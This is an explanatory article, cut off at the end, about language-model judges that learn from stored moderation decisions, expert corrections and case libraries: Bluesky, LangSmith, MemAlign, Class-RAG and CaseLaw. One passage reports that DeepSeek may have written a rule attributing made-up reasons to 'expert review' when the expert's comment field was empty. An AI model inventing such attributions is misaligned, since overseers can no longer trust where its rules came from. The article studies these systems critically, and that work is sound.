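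Similar examples can help a model moderate. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports that they beat random ones at detecting illicit promotion, although the gap narrowed with 32 or more examples. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, the model that Song and colleagues used to rank examples, on the Bluesky posts. They gave it the five most similar posts from the rest of the test set, whatever their labels, with the researchers' verdicts of safe or unsafe. Jev's recall, the share of unsafe posts it found, rose from 72.9% to 84.0%, and its precision rose slightly, from 73.5% to 74.8%.

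A second model, Laya, did less well. When it was asked for the probability that a post was unsafe, the examples led it to flag so many posts that its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5%.

Mazzoni and Failla's case library was 70% safe posts, many of them by ordinary users, and had no quota. That fits the explanation above, but they also changed other things. They used researchers' labels instead of Bluesky's and gave their models captions instead of images. Their library was also unusually helpful, because the near-moderated posts are by design close neighbours of the moderated ones. A cleaner test would repeat the original experiment with similar violations but replace the organisations' posts with equally similar harmless posts from ordinary users.

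### Examples compared with the written policy

Majumdar and colleagues also gave the judges Bluesky's policy without any examples. The policy is about 3,000 words long and consists of the label definitions, the community guidelines and detailed rules on what each label covers. The table compares the policy with typical examples, the best of the three kinds, for three models. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model from Google and GPT-5.6 Terra is from OpenAI. Both companies have since released stronger models.

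| Set and model | Precision: policy → examples | Recall: policy → examples | F1: policy → examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Random, Gemma 4 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.52 → 0.47 |
| Random, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.88 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Near-moderated, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.87 → 0.88 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
| Near-moderated, Gemma 4 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.88 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.82 |
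| Near-moderated, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.72 → 0.63 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

Gemini, the best model, did almost equally well with the policy or the examples. The other two found more of the unsafe posts with examples but also raised more false alarms. These changes can offset each other in the F1 score. On random posts, GPT-5.6's recall rose from 0.58 to 0.88, but its F1 hardly changed. Other open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, did worse with examples than with the policy.

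The F1 scores on random posts depend on very few unsafe posts. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, and the published recall figures fit a total of 24 (presumably the other three contained videos, which the experiment left out). If the total was 24, Gemini found 16 of them both with and without examples, and the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 comes from one extra false alarm. Finding one more unsafe post would have raised its score with examples to about 0.62. The comparison between typical and similar examples is more reliable, because the false-alarm rates come from more than 900 harmless posts and ten models.

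Much of the policy's benefit came from the detailed rules, which roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. The rules for "rude" exempt crude language that doesn't attack anybody, such as swearing in exasperation. Examples of violations can't easily convey an exemption like this. Safe examples could if they included harmless swearing, but posts from universities and government departments are unlikely to contain any.

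Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules were partly the researchers' own work. For the labels that software applies, the researchers had Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, turn the documentation of Bluesky's image classifier into policy points. For the other labels, they drew on Bluesky's transparency report. A platform with its own internal rules might get better results from the written policy. It might also get better results from using policy and examples together. The researchers did not try this because the examples already strained the models' context windows.

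Examples were also much more expensive. The table shows the cost of judging the whole test set.

| Model | Full policy | Typical examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $41 | $113 | $494 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $63 | $2,001 | $2,553 |

With typical examples, GPT-5.6 cost about 50 cents per post, compared with less than two cents with the policy. Gemma 4 took about one second per post with the policy and nearly 15 seconds with similar examples. With typical examples it took around six seconds, about 6.5 times as long as with the policy. Typical and random examples stay the same for every post, so a system can process them once and reuse the result, but it has to process similar examples afresh each time. Explicit examples also triggered Google's safety filter, which blocked 11.4% of the requests about moderated posts when the prompts had examples, compared with at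 most 0.7% with the policy alone.

### Which of Bluesky's errors the judges repeated

The researchers judged about one in six moderated posts safe and about one in three near-moderated posts unsafe. By their standard, Bluesky had wrongly labelled the first group and missed the second.

The false-alarm figure needs two qualifications. First, the sample gives each label equal weight, but about two-thirds of Bluesky's labels are "porn", which the researchers always upheld, so the platform's overall rate of false alarms is probably lower. But the quota in the prompts also gives each label equal weight, so the prompts contain more doubtful labels than a random sample of Bluesky's decisions would. Second, some of the false alarms may not be errors. According to Singh and colleagues, 97% of the "rude" posts in the sample were replies, and the researchers judged them without the conversation. A Bluesky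 moderator may have seen that a mild-looking reply was part of a pile-on.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each judge repeated Bluesky's errors. The estimates for false alarms are rounded to the nearest five points, because the underlying figures have only two decimals.

| Model | False alarms repeated: policy → typical examples | Omissions repeated: policy → typical examples |
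|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% → 60% | 13% → 12% |
| Gemma 4 | 70% → 85% | 12% → 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70% → 85% | 14% → 5% |

The judges repeated most of Bluesky's false alarms even without seeing any of its decisions, so the examples account for at most the extra 15 points for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6. Majumdar and colleagues looked at the 27 moderated posts that Gemma 4 judged safe with the policy and unsafe with examples. By the reference labels, 22 of them were safe, including mild insults such as "You're going to hell".

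Even this increase may come from a greater tendency to flag posts in general, rather than from inherited bias. On random posts, typical examples raised Gemma 4's false alarms from about 22 to nearly 50. None of the wrongly flagged posts had a Bluesky label, because the researchers upheld every label that Bluesky had applied in that set. Gemma 4 had therefore become more likely to flag even posts that Bluesky had not labelled. A judge that flags more posts will repeat more of the platform's false alarms, even if it has learned nothing about the platform's particular mistakes. To separate the two effects, one could correct the labels of the doubtful examples and see whether the judge still repeats the same false alarms.

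The judges did not repeat Bluesky's omissions. With examples, they flagged between 88% and 98% of the unsafe near-moderated posts, all of which Bluesky had left unlabelled. This isn't surprising, because the prompts didn't include the omissions. A false alarm enters a case library as an example of a violation, but an omission enters only if someone uses an unlabelled post as a safe example, and here all the safe examples came from verified organisations.

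Missing labels are also a poor guide to Bluesky's standards. Its software labels an image only if the classifier's score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe posts that the software had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score fell short of the threshold, and in the other 14, the software had no rule for what the image showed. Human moderators mostly see only posts that users report, so often nobody has judged an unlabelled post.

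This complicates the most natural improvement, which is to use safe examples from ordinary users. A platform has millions of unlabelled posts to choose from, but those that most resemble violations are both the most useful as safe examples and the most likely to be violations that were never labelled. In the near-moderated set, more than a third would have had the wrong label. People would need to check such posts before a judge could use them as examples.

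## Expert corrections and explanations stored for a judge

The examples in the Reddit and Bluesky experiments were ordinary moderation decisions, which people had made without intending them for a judge. A company can also build a case library from its judge's mistakes. An expert reviews some of the judge's verdicts, corrects the wrong ones and, ideally, writes down why they were wrong.

### Corrections as examples

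LangSmith, a service for testing applications built on language models, has offered this since 2024. Chase (2024), in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*, describes the procedure:

1. The judge scores something the application has written.
2. A person who disagrees changes the score and can add an explanation.
3. LangSmith stores the item with the corrected score and the explanation.
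4. Later prompts to the judge include stored corrections as examples.

LangChain's LangSmith gives the judge five corrections by default, according to the company's guide *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*. If the library holds more than five, LangSmith picks among them at random, so a correction about a refund may appear in a prompt about a forgotten password.

A library of corrections is also an unrepresentative sample of the items a judge reviews, because it contains only those the judge got wrong. If a judge is too lenient, nearly every correction will lower a score. The judge's examples will then mostly have low scores, even if most of the items it reviews are good, and it may become too strict. Chase gives no measurements of whether the procedure makes a judge more accurate.

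### MemAlign's rules and cases

*MemAlign*, from the data and AI company Databricks, describes the company's own system, which adds retrieval and general rules. The system, also called MemAlign, is part of MLflow, an open-source toolkit for developing AI applications. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* lists MemAlign as the default way to adapt a judge to human ratings, although MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* warns that it may still change.

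MemAlign has two stores, which Databricks calls semantic and episodic memory. One holds rules and the other holds past cases. To see how they work, take a judge that decides whether a user's request is safe. In one of Databricks' examples, a user writes "Delete all files in the home directory", and the judge approves the request because the language is appropriate. An expert rejects it because the intent is malicious. The correction then goes into both stores:

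- A language model turns the expert's comment into a general rule. Databricks' example of such a rule is "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language."
- The case library receives the request itself, with the expert's judgement.

For each new request, the prompt contains every rule in the first store and the most similar cases from the second, five by default. If somebody politely asks for a colleague's password, the case about deleting files may not be among those five, but the prompt still includes the rule. If somebody asks to empty the downloads folder, the search will probably find the file-deletion case, which could mislead the judge because the wording is similar but the new request is harmless.

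Real corrections from a similar system show how much depends on the model that writes the rules. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) had legal experts correct judges that assessed chatbots' answers. One chatbot declined to explain how to smear a company with false information, but then described how such campaigns work. An expert commented that this was not a refusal. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, turned the comment into a rule that a chatbot has answered if it turns down the harmful part of a request and then gives acceptable information. It also wrote an example with the correct verdict and the expert's reason.

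In another published correction, the expert's comment field is empty, yet the resulting rule is a long paragraph of legal guidance, and the stored example attributes its reasons to "expert review". Either the published table omits the comment or DeepSeek made up the reasons, and someone who later reads the rule cannot tell which.

### MemAlign compared with prompt optimisers

Databricks tested MemAlign on five kinds of judgement:

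| What the judge assesses | Data |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer is correct | FinanceBench, HotpotQA |
| Whether an answer is faithful to its source | HaluBench |
| Whether a health answer is safe | Internal data from the company Flo Health, with 12 criteria |
| Which of two texts is better | Two subsets of Auto-J |
| How good an answer is, from 1 to 5 | Ten criteria from the Feedback Collection |

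The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now out of date. For each dataset, it learned from up to 50 items, retrieved five cases at a time, and was tested on the remaining items. Databricks compared MemAlign with three automatic prompt optimisers, MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA, which try different prompts and keep the ones that score best on labelled items.

On the ten criteria from the Feedback Collection, MemAlign took about 40 seconds to set up and cost three cents, while the optimisers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost one to five dollars. But searching the case library adds 0.8 to 1 second to every later verdict. If the judge handles items one after another, these delays add up to the time saved in setup after roughly 500 to 6,000 verdicts. Quick, cheap setup therefore matters most to a company whose experts correct the judge often and want to see the effect at once.

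On unseen items, MemAlign did better than the optimisers at judging whether answers were correct and about as well on the other four kinds of judgement. On items it had already seen, it often scored above 90%, while the optimisers tended to level off between 70% and 90%.

The score on seen items is weak evidence of learning. When a training item comes up again, the nearest case in the library can be that same item, stored with the expert's verdict, so the judge only has to copy it. A look-up table of the training items would score 100% without any language model. The result does support Databricks' claim that MemAlign doesn't repeat errors it has already fixed. But only the unseen items test whether the judge can apply a correction to something new, and on those MemAlign's main advantage was its lower cost.

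Databricks developed MemAlign, offers it to customers and ran these tests itself. It also didn't compare MemAlign with a nearest-neighbour vote among the same 50 items, which would have been even cheaper.

Cui and colleagues at Tongji University, who are independent of the company, tested their own version of the method. They gave 50 corrections to a judge that used GPT-5.4-nano, then had it assess 249 new answers. Its agreement with the majority of three legal experts rose from a kappa of 0.620 to 0.742. The published figures imply that 22 of the answers broke the rules. The judge found 13 of these without the corrections and 18 with them, while its false alarms rose from five to seven. A majority vote of three judges with corrections found 21 violations, with two false alarms. The improvement is plausible, but the corrections themselves account for only five more violations found.

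### Rules without cases

Databricks found that removing either the stored rules or the stored cases lowered a judge's agreement with the reference scores. The cases therefore helped in this test, even though a rule applies to far more items than a single case does. The test covered one criterion from the Feedback Collection, whether an AI system interprets industry jargon correctly.

In a second experiment at Databricks, described in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues had nine judges grade notebooks (documents that combine code and its results) written by an AI system. Each judge scored one aspect of the work from 1 to 3. Human experts graded 50 notebooks with short justifications. The researchers split the notebooks into four parts and tested the judges on each part using corrections from the other three,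 so no judge could look up corrections to the notebook it was grading.

The judge's error is the average difference between its score and the experts'. The table shows how much MemAlign reduced this error, in points on the three-point scale.

| Aspect | Reduction with rules and cases | Reduction with rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Using the trained model | 0.438 | 0.294 (not significant) |
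| Filling in missing data | 0.421 | None |
| Logging the results | No significant change | Error rose by 0.334 |

With both stores, the judges improved significantly on the first three aspects and on none of the other six. Without the cases, most of the results were worse, and the judges became significantly less accurate on two aspects they had previously graded well. This may be because a rule specifies what to look for but not how much it should affect the score. An expert might comment that a notebook should log more of its results and still give it a 3. The stored case includes that score, but a rule distilled from the comment could lead the judge to mark down every notebook with the same gap.

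The experiment is small. The error on missing data fell by 89%, but the published averages are consistent with as few as 19 notebooks, in which case the total error fell from nine points to one. The original judges were too generous, so some of the improvement may have come simply from seeing that experts give low scores. An instruction to mark more strictly might have achieved part of the same improvement.

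Nosov and colleagues had expected the cases to help little, because with so few notebooks the nearest one may not be very similar. The cases did help, but the study didn't compare them with randomly chosen notebooks, so it doesn't show that retrieval helped. On Bluesky, random examples misled most judges less than similar ones did.

### What an explanation adds to a label

Explanations take experts longer to write than labels, so it matters whether a judge uses them. Databricks compared labels alone, comments alone and both together on the jargon criterion. With five or fewer training items, comments worked slightly better than labels, and the gap narrowed with more items. Databricks concludes that experts with time for only a few cases should explain their reasoning, and that labels alone may otherwise be enough. The evidence for this advice is thin because it comes from one criterion, and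 because GPT-4, not human experts, wrote the scores and comments in the Feedback Collection.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the largest test with human explanations, had 32 trained annotators choose between pairs of chatbot answers or mark them as equally good. They then watched a replay of their work and explained their reasons aloud. Models had to predict each annotator's other choices from one to eight random examples of that person's judgements. Examples with spoken reasons gave the largest gains, up to 9.9 percentage points over a zero-shot judge. That figure includes the effect of the labels, so the explanations themselves added less than that.

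The experiment makes it unlikely that explanations help only by making the examples longer. The researchers also tried adding a log of each annotator's behaviour on the page, such as what they looked at and for how long, and this often made the predictions worse.

A smaller study, *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026), found a similar result. It had models predict another player's choices in the party game Cards Against Humanity. Showing the models the player's past choices improved their predictions the most, and adding the reasons for those choices improved them further.

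Explanations can be unnecessary on tasks with a right answer. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) found that models shown wrong and right answers to maths problems side by side gained almost nothing from explanations of the errors. This may be relevant to corrections, which also pair a wrong verdict with a right one. LangSmith's examples, however, contain only the corrected score, not the judge's original one.

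In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4o judges more consistently when it sees more explained examples. They had it rate answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, it gave nearly half of the answers a different rating on a second run. They then added random examples with ratings and explanations that GPT-4o itself had written. Agreement between two runs rose with the number of examples, until it levelled off at around 256.

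Adding examples without explanations made almost no difference to this consistency. But those examples contained only questions and answers, without ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what the explanations contributed. Agreement between two runs also doesn't show that the ratings were right, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly consistent. To check quality, the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare its own evaluations, and it preferred those written with many examples. They did not compare any ratings with human ones.

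### Whether models follow the reasons

Explained examples could improve a judge's decisions even if it doesn't use the content of the explanations. One way to test this is to attach the wrong explanations to the examples. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, using four older models and six datasets of reasoning and classification problems. Each prompt had six examples with correct labels. In some prompts, the researchers swapped the explanations among examples from the same dataset, and in others they used explanations from a different dataset.

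Average accuracy fell by 10.2 points when the researchers swapped explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, and by 7.5 points when they used explanations from another dataset. Swapping human explanations lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but did not lower it on common-sense questions. The models therefore made some use of what the explanations said, since swapping them would have changed nothing if the models had used only the labels. They still solved many of the problems, however. Part of the drop may have another cause, because the researchers compared these prompts with ones whose examples they had selected for the quality of their explanations.

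Their results also suggest that much of the gain from explanations came from getting the models to reason before answering. On the two datasets with human explanations, accuracy was hardly better, or slightly worse, than with labels alone. The big gains were on sarcasm detection, where explanations from GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy from 58.7% to 80.1%, and on logic puzzles, where they raised it from 67.1% to 90.0%. But the models reached 75.2% and 80.6% without any examples when they were simply told to reason step by step. Current models often do this anyway, so they may have less to gain from explanations.

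An explanation that fits the case but gives a bad reason is more worrying for a judge than a mismatched one, which is easy to spot. The railway's staff wrote "equipment fault" next to broken lifts, which was true but ignored the stranded passengers. To test whether a judge follows such reasons, one could keep a past complaint and its rating of 2 and change only the explanation, from "equipment fault" to "the passengers took the stairs". The judge would then rate a new complaint about a broken lift from somebody who can't use stairs. If it follows the reasons, it should give a higher rating with the second explanation than with the first. Dhaini and colleagues tested neither this kind of explanation nor this kind of task.

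A judge and a human may reject the same text for different reasons, and checking only the judge's labels can hide this disagreement. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) concerns judges of the short texts that tell users why a service recommends something. The researchers had a second model compare the judge's reasons with the human's, and its assessments matched those of trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. They used the disagreements it found to revise the judge's written criteria. When they instead used only disagreements over labels, the agreement between reasons fell sharply on one criterion in every round.

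### Conflicting and outdated corrections

Experts also disagree, sometimes because one has made a mistake and sometimes because their values differ. Nosov and colleagues found no improvement in the judge's grading of data exploration, the aspect on which the human graders disagreed most. Its error there rose by 0.130 points, though not significantly. The judge may have done slightly better without the stored cases, perhaps because they included grades that the experts disputed.

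LangSmith can store two experts' contradictory corrections in the same library, and the judge's verdict may depend on which one is randomly drawn. In MemAlign, contradictory rules would be more disruptive than contradictory cases, because the judge receives every rule each time but receives a case only when the new item resembles it. MLflow recommends collecting feedback from several experts to reduce individual bias, and writing down shared criteria beforehand.

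Cui and colleagues checked each new rule for conflicts with the existing ones before adding it. They also kept a third store for borderline cases. When an expert's only comment on a verdict was "Hard to say", the system recorded the case there instead of creating a rule or an ordinary example. This seems better than forcing a doubtful case into one class or the other, but they did not test the third store separately.

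Corrections can also go out of date, and a change of policy can make much of a library wrong at once. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) that kept using database tables after somebody had renamed or deleted them. It also describes agents that cited their own faulty notebooks from earlier runs and then relied on the results with even more confidence. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in experiments, where a wrong record affected the current task and, if the agent stored the result, the error could spread to later ones. A judge's library is less exposed to this if it contains only decisions that a person has reviewed than if it also stores every verdict that nobody objected to.

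Removing a bad correction is simple if it exists only as a case. If a model has also distilled a rule from it, somebody has to find and remove the rule as well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error that affects behaviour through retrieval and one that a system writes into a new generalisation. Deleting the original case stops the retrieval but does not correct the generalisation. MLflow's "unalign" function removes selected corrections together with what MemAlign learned from them. This requires a record of which corrections each rule came from. It is less clear what should happen to a rule that draws on five corrections when an expert withdraws one, but distilling the rule again from the remaining four would be safest.

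The same difficulty arises when a customer asks a company to delete private information. Databricks gives the example of a rule about which tables to combine for "company Y". The rule contains no customer records, but the choice of tables could reveal that somebody is thinking of buying company Y. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems for language models, recommends linking stored memories to their sources, logging deletions and periodically reviewing the contents.

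## Voting by past cases at Xiaohongshu when the rules change

A platform that changes its rules can update its judge by editing the case library. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind at Meta. For each new prompt to an AI image generator, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, with explanations. A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters then judges the prompt. On one unfamiliar dataset, adding 1,691 new examples to the library raised the model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.23 to 0.79. This measure summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

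However, the model didn't follow every edit. When Chen and colleagues reversed all the labels in the library and removed the explanations, more than 99% of the verdicts on safe prompts changed to "unsafe", but only 12% of the verdicts on unsafe prompts changed to "safe". They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. A platform that relaxes its rules might therefore struggle to make such a judge allow content it used to forbid.

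*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in which the final decision is made by a vote among past cases, not by a language model. When the rules change, moderators relabel the affected cases. CaseLaw is unrelated to Case Law Grounding, in which a model picks the precedents.

### The voting rule

CaseLaw reaches a verdict in four steps:

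1. A model called NoteCap turns the post into structured text. It copies out six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments word for word, then adds the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint. Other software supplies the words that appear in images or that people speak in videos.
2. A search using the embedding of this text finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000.
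3. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided that its similarity to the post reaches a threshold stored with that case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label whose voting cases are more similar to the post on average. If no case reaches its threshold, a human moderator decides.

In symbols, the number of votes for a label *ℓ* is

$$n_\ell = \left|\{\,c_i \in N_{16}(x) : y_i = \ell \ \text{and}\ s_i \ge \tau_i\,\}\right|$$

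where $N_{16}(x)$ is the set of 16 cases nearest to the post *x*, and $y_i$, $s_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the label, similarity and threshold of case $c_i$. Similarity decides whether a case can vote but gives it no extra weight. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) uses a weighted vote instead, in which closer cases count for more.

Here is an invented example with four retrieved cases instead of 16. Xiaohongshu wants to limit hostility between men and women, and somebody posts, "My ex borrowed money from me for two years and never paid it back."

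| Past case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic thanks to "all the generous men out there" | Mid-risk | 0.90 | 0.93 | No |
| "My ex-husband never once paid for dinner" | Mid-risk | 0.88 | 0.80 | Yes |
| A mild argument about who should pay on dates | Low-risk | 0.86 | 0.82 | Yes |
| "Men will live off you if you let them" | Mid-risk | 0.81 | 0.78 | Yes |

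The verdict is mid-risk, by two votes to one. Suppose a new rule exempts factual remarks about one person, and a moderator relabels the case about the ex-husband as safe. Safe, low-risk and mid-risk then have one vote each, and safe wins because its case is the most similar. If the sarcastic post could also vote, the verdict would still be mid-risk. That post has a high threshold because its hostility is only implied, so a harmless post can easily resemble it.

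Lu and colleagues set the thresholds using 5,000 validation posts, balancing violations found against false alarms. The system retrieves 16 of the 40,000 cases for each post, so the average case is retrieved for only two validation posts. Many thresholds must therefore be based on very little evidence. None of the published experiments removes the thresholds, so it is unclear how much they help.

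In a test on 2,000 posts, half of them safe, embedding NoteCap's text instead of the original posts raised precision and recall from 65–69% to 85–88%. A model therefore still has a large influence on the verdict, because it selects the parts of the post that the search compares. NoteCap was also more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol. Over five runs, the five nearest cases never changed for any post when NoteCap wrote the structured text, but they changed for 11.6% of safe posts when GPT-6.1 Sol wrote it.

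### A simulated change of policy

To test CaseLaw, the researchers split 50,000 public posts into a library of 40,000, a validation set of 5,000 and a test set of 5,000. Twenty expert moderators rated each post as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk for hostility between the sexes.

The policy change was simulated. Safety experts wrote four exemptions, covering non-hostile emotion (such as missing a former partner), constructive views, legal or safety advice unrelated to current controversies, and factual discussion of one person. These exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, always to a lower risk level.

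The table gives precision and recall in per cent, first averaged over the four levels and then for mid-risk posts alone. All methods except CaseLaw use a language model to decide.

| Method | All levels: old → new policy | Mid-risk: old → new policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6/83.9 → 82.9/82.8 | 84.8/81.0 → 80.4/85.4 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5/78.6 → 66.0/66.1 | 78.5/76.3 → 62.3/66.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2/76.6 → 65.1/65.6 | 76.3/74.0 → 61.1/65.4 |
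| Fixed examples | 64.9/64.9 → 54.1/53.8 | 64.6/63.4 → 47.6/47.0 |
| Zero-shot | 49.8/49.8 → 45.9/46.1 | 52.0/53.0 → 39.7/43.5 |

"Fixed" here means that nobody updates the examples' labels when the policy changes. The examples still vary from post to post, because the judge gets cases retrieved from CaseLaw's original library.

### What the outdated cases did

With fixed examples, precision and recall on mid-risk posts both fell by about 17 points. The old labels can't explain the whole drop, because precision also fell by 12.3 points and recall by 9.5 for the zero-shot judge, which was given no past cases. Even after the change, fixed examples beat zero-shot on both measures at all four risk levels, presumably because four-fifths of the labels were still right.

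Comparing the benefit of examples under the two policies gives a fairer estimate of the harm from outdated labels. With examples, the judge scored about 15 points higher than zero-shot on average under the old policy, and about 8 points higher under the new one. The outdated labels may therefore have removed roughly half that benefit. The true share could be lower, because the zero-shot prompt included the policy and Lu and colleagues don't say whether the prompt with fixed examples did.

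Zero-shot's performance fell even though the policy was in its prompt, possibly because the model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is bad at following changed rules. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on images that are acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. It scored 18.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit only for getting both verdicts right, and 29.8 when it reasoned first. Zero-shot's losses at Xiaohongshu were almost entirely on mid-risk and high-risk posts, as one would expect if the model kept flagging posts that the new policy exempts.

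An older experiment at Google isolates the effect of a wrong label better. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, gave a model the policy and five retrieved examples, then reversed the label of one example. The larger of their two models, both long out of date, became less accurate on each of these policies:

| Policy | Correct labels | One label reversed |
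|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Harassment | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| Election misinformation | 98.2% | 94.0% |

Xiaohongshu's outdated library also has one wrong label in five. But Thomas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, whereas a change of policy concentrates them among similar cases. For a factual post about one ex-boyfriend, the system will mostly retrieve other posts about individual exes, and the new policy may have made nearly all of their labels wrong. An average over the whole test set therefore understates the harm to the people whose posts the new rule was supposed to protect.

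If a platform can't relabel its cases immediately, it may help to tell the judge which ones are out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents led models to give wrong answers to software questions they had answered correctly without any documents. Changing only a document's date made little difference, but text that made clear when the information had stopped applying changed the answers sharply. By analogy, a note that moderators decided a case under a repealed rule should work better than a bare date, and this would be easy to test.

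### What the other methods received

CaseLaw's steady results depend on new labels. If the changes were spread evenly over the dataset, about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases were relabelled. According to the appendix, no method received the experts' notes on which posts were exempt and why. But CaseLaw had the new labels, which contain much of the same information.

The fixed examples kept their old labels by design. It is less clear whether the two strongest competitors, Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model, were updated after the change. Lu and colleagues describe Class-RAG's library as editable, but they don't say in the paper or its appendix whether anybody edited it, or whether they retrained the fine-tuned model.

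Under the new policy, Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model did about as well as they would have by repeating their old verdicts. Class-RAG had been right about 78.6% of the time. If it was equally accurate on all kinds of post, repeating its verdicts would make it right on 78.6% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, or 63% of all posts. The new labels might also turn some of its old mistakes into correct answers, adding at most four points. That gives a range of 63% to 67%, and its average recall under the new policy was 66.1%. The same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives 61% to 66%, and it scored 65.6%. CaseLaw would have scored between 67% and 70% by repeating its old verdicts, but it scored 82.8%.

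Perhaps nobody relabelled Class-RAG's library, or perhaps the new labels had little effect on the model. Every exemption lowers the risk level, and in Meta's own test, edits in that direction mostly failed to change Class-RAG's decisions. Either way, the results under the old policy compare the methods themselves better, because every method then had current information. CaseLaw led Class-RAG by about 5 points under the old policy and by about 17 after the change. Most of the larger lead probably comes from CaseLaw's use of the new labels. Giving the same relabelled cases to a language model would show how much of the lead depends on voting.

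Moderators at Xiaohongshu find the cases they need to relabel by using keywords and searching for posts similar to a few examples. The paper doesn't report how many affected cases this search misses. A policy that forbids something new could be harder to adopt than these exemptions if the library has no cases of it or if NoteCap's text leaves out relevant details.

### What belongs in the library

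Lu and colleagues also varied the library itself. With 1,000 cases, the average F1 over the four levels was 64.0%, and with 40,000 it was 83.8%. Retrieving more cases for each vote helped up to a point. As the number rose from 4 to 16, precision on safe posts went from 77% to 85% and recall from 76% to 88%. Going from 16 to 24 changed no result by more than two points. (In Meta's test of Class-RAG, the gains levelled off at around eight examples.)

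A label that is common in the library can dominate the vote because it has more cases to retrieve. This happens without any model reading the labels, so it is a separate problem from label balance inside a prompt. When the researchers made the most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest, average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. The researchers recommend keeping roughly equal numbers of cases for each label.

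That advice may suit their test better than a real feed. The published scores imply that only about a quarter of the validation posts were safe, so a balanced library matched the mix of posts in the test. They also imply that CaseLaw flagged about 11% of safe posts as risky. On a feed where 5% of posts are risky, the same error rates would produce 47 correct flags and about 105 false alarms for every 1,000 posts. A library with more safe cases might reduce the false alarms but miss more violations.

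Near-duplicates distort the vote in a different way. Suppose one moderator wrongly labels a popular joke as high-risk, and the library takes in ten slightly different copies with the same label. A new version of the joke may then retrieve all ten, giving a single mistaken judgement a majority of the 16 possible votes.

In the experiment, average F1 fell to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases in the library had near-duplicates. The library still had 17,240 distinct groups of cases, yet it did worse than a library of only 5,000 cases, which scored 72.3%. The loss of variety can't explain this, so the duplicates probably lowered the score by crowding other cases out of the vote. The researchers did not check whether wrong labels were responsible.

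CaseLaw's library could pick up such errors as it grows. The system logs the posts it handles, and moderators check a sample from each batch. If they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels, the batch can enter the library. A batch of 1,000 posts could pass with 50 wrong labels, and if those 50 posts are copies of the same joke, they could fill all 16 places whenever somebody posts it again.

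## Predicting one person's or group's ratings from other people's cases

Most of the judges discussed so far had to find one correct verdict for each item. When people's values differ, the correct answer depends on whose rating the judge is predicting. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to lie to a friend to spare her feelings, and the chatbot recommends telling the truth. Maria likes plain advice and rates the reply 5. Tom thinks chatbots shouldn't give moral advice at all and rates it 2. The judge has to predict Priya's rating.

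Retrieving cases with similar text doesn't help here. Both stored cases contain the same reply that Priya will see, so both have a similarity of 1, but their ratings are three points apart. The average rating, 3.5, is wrong for both Maria and Tom and may well be wrong for Priya. The judge needs information about which of the two Priya resembles, and the reply doesn't provide it.

### Matching the user as well as the item

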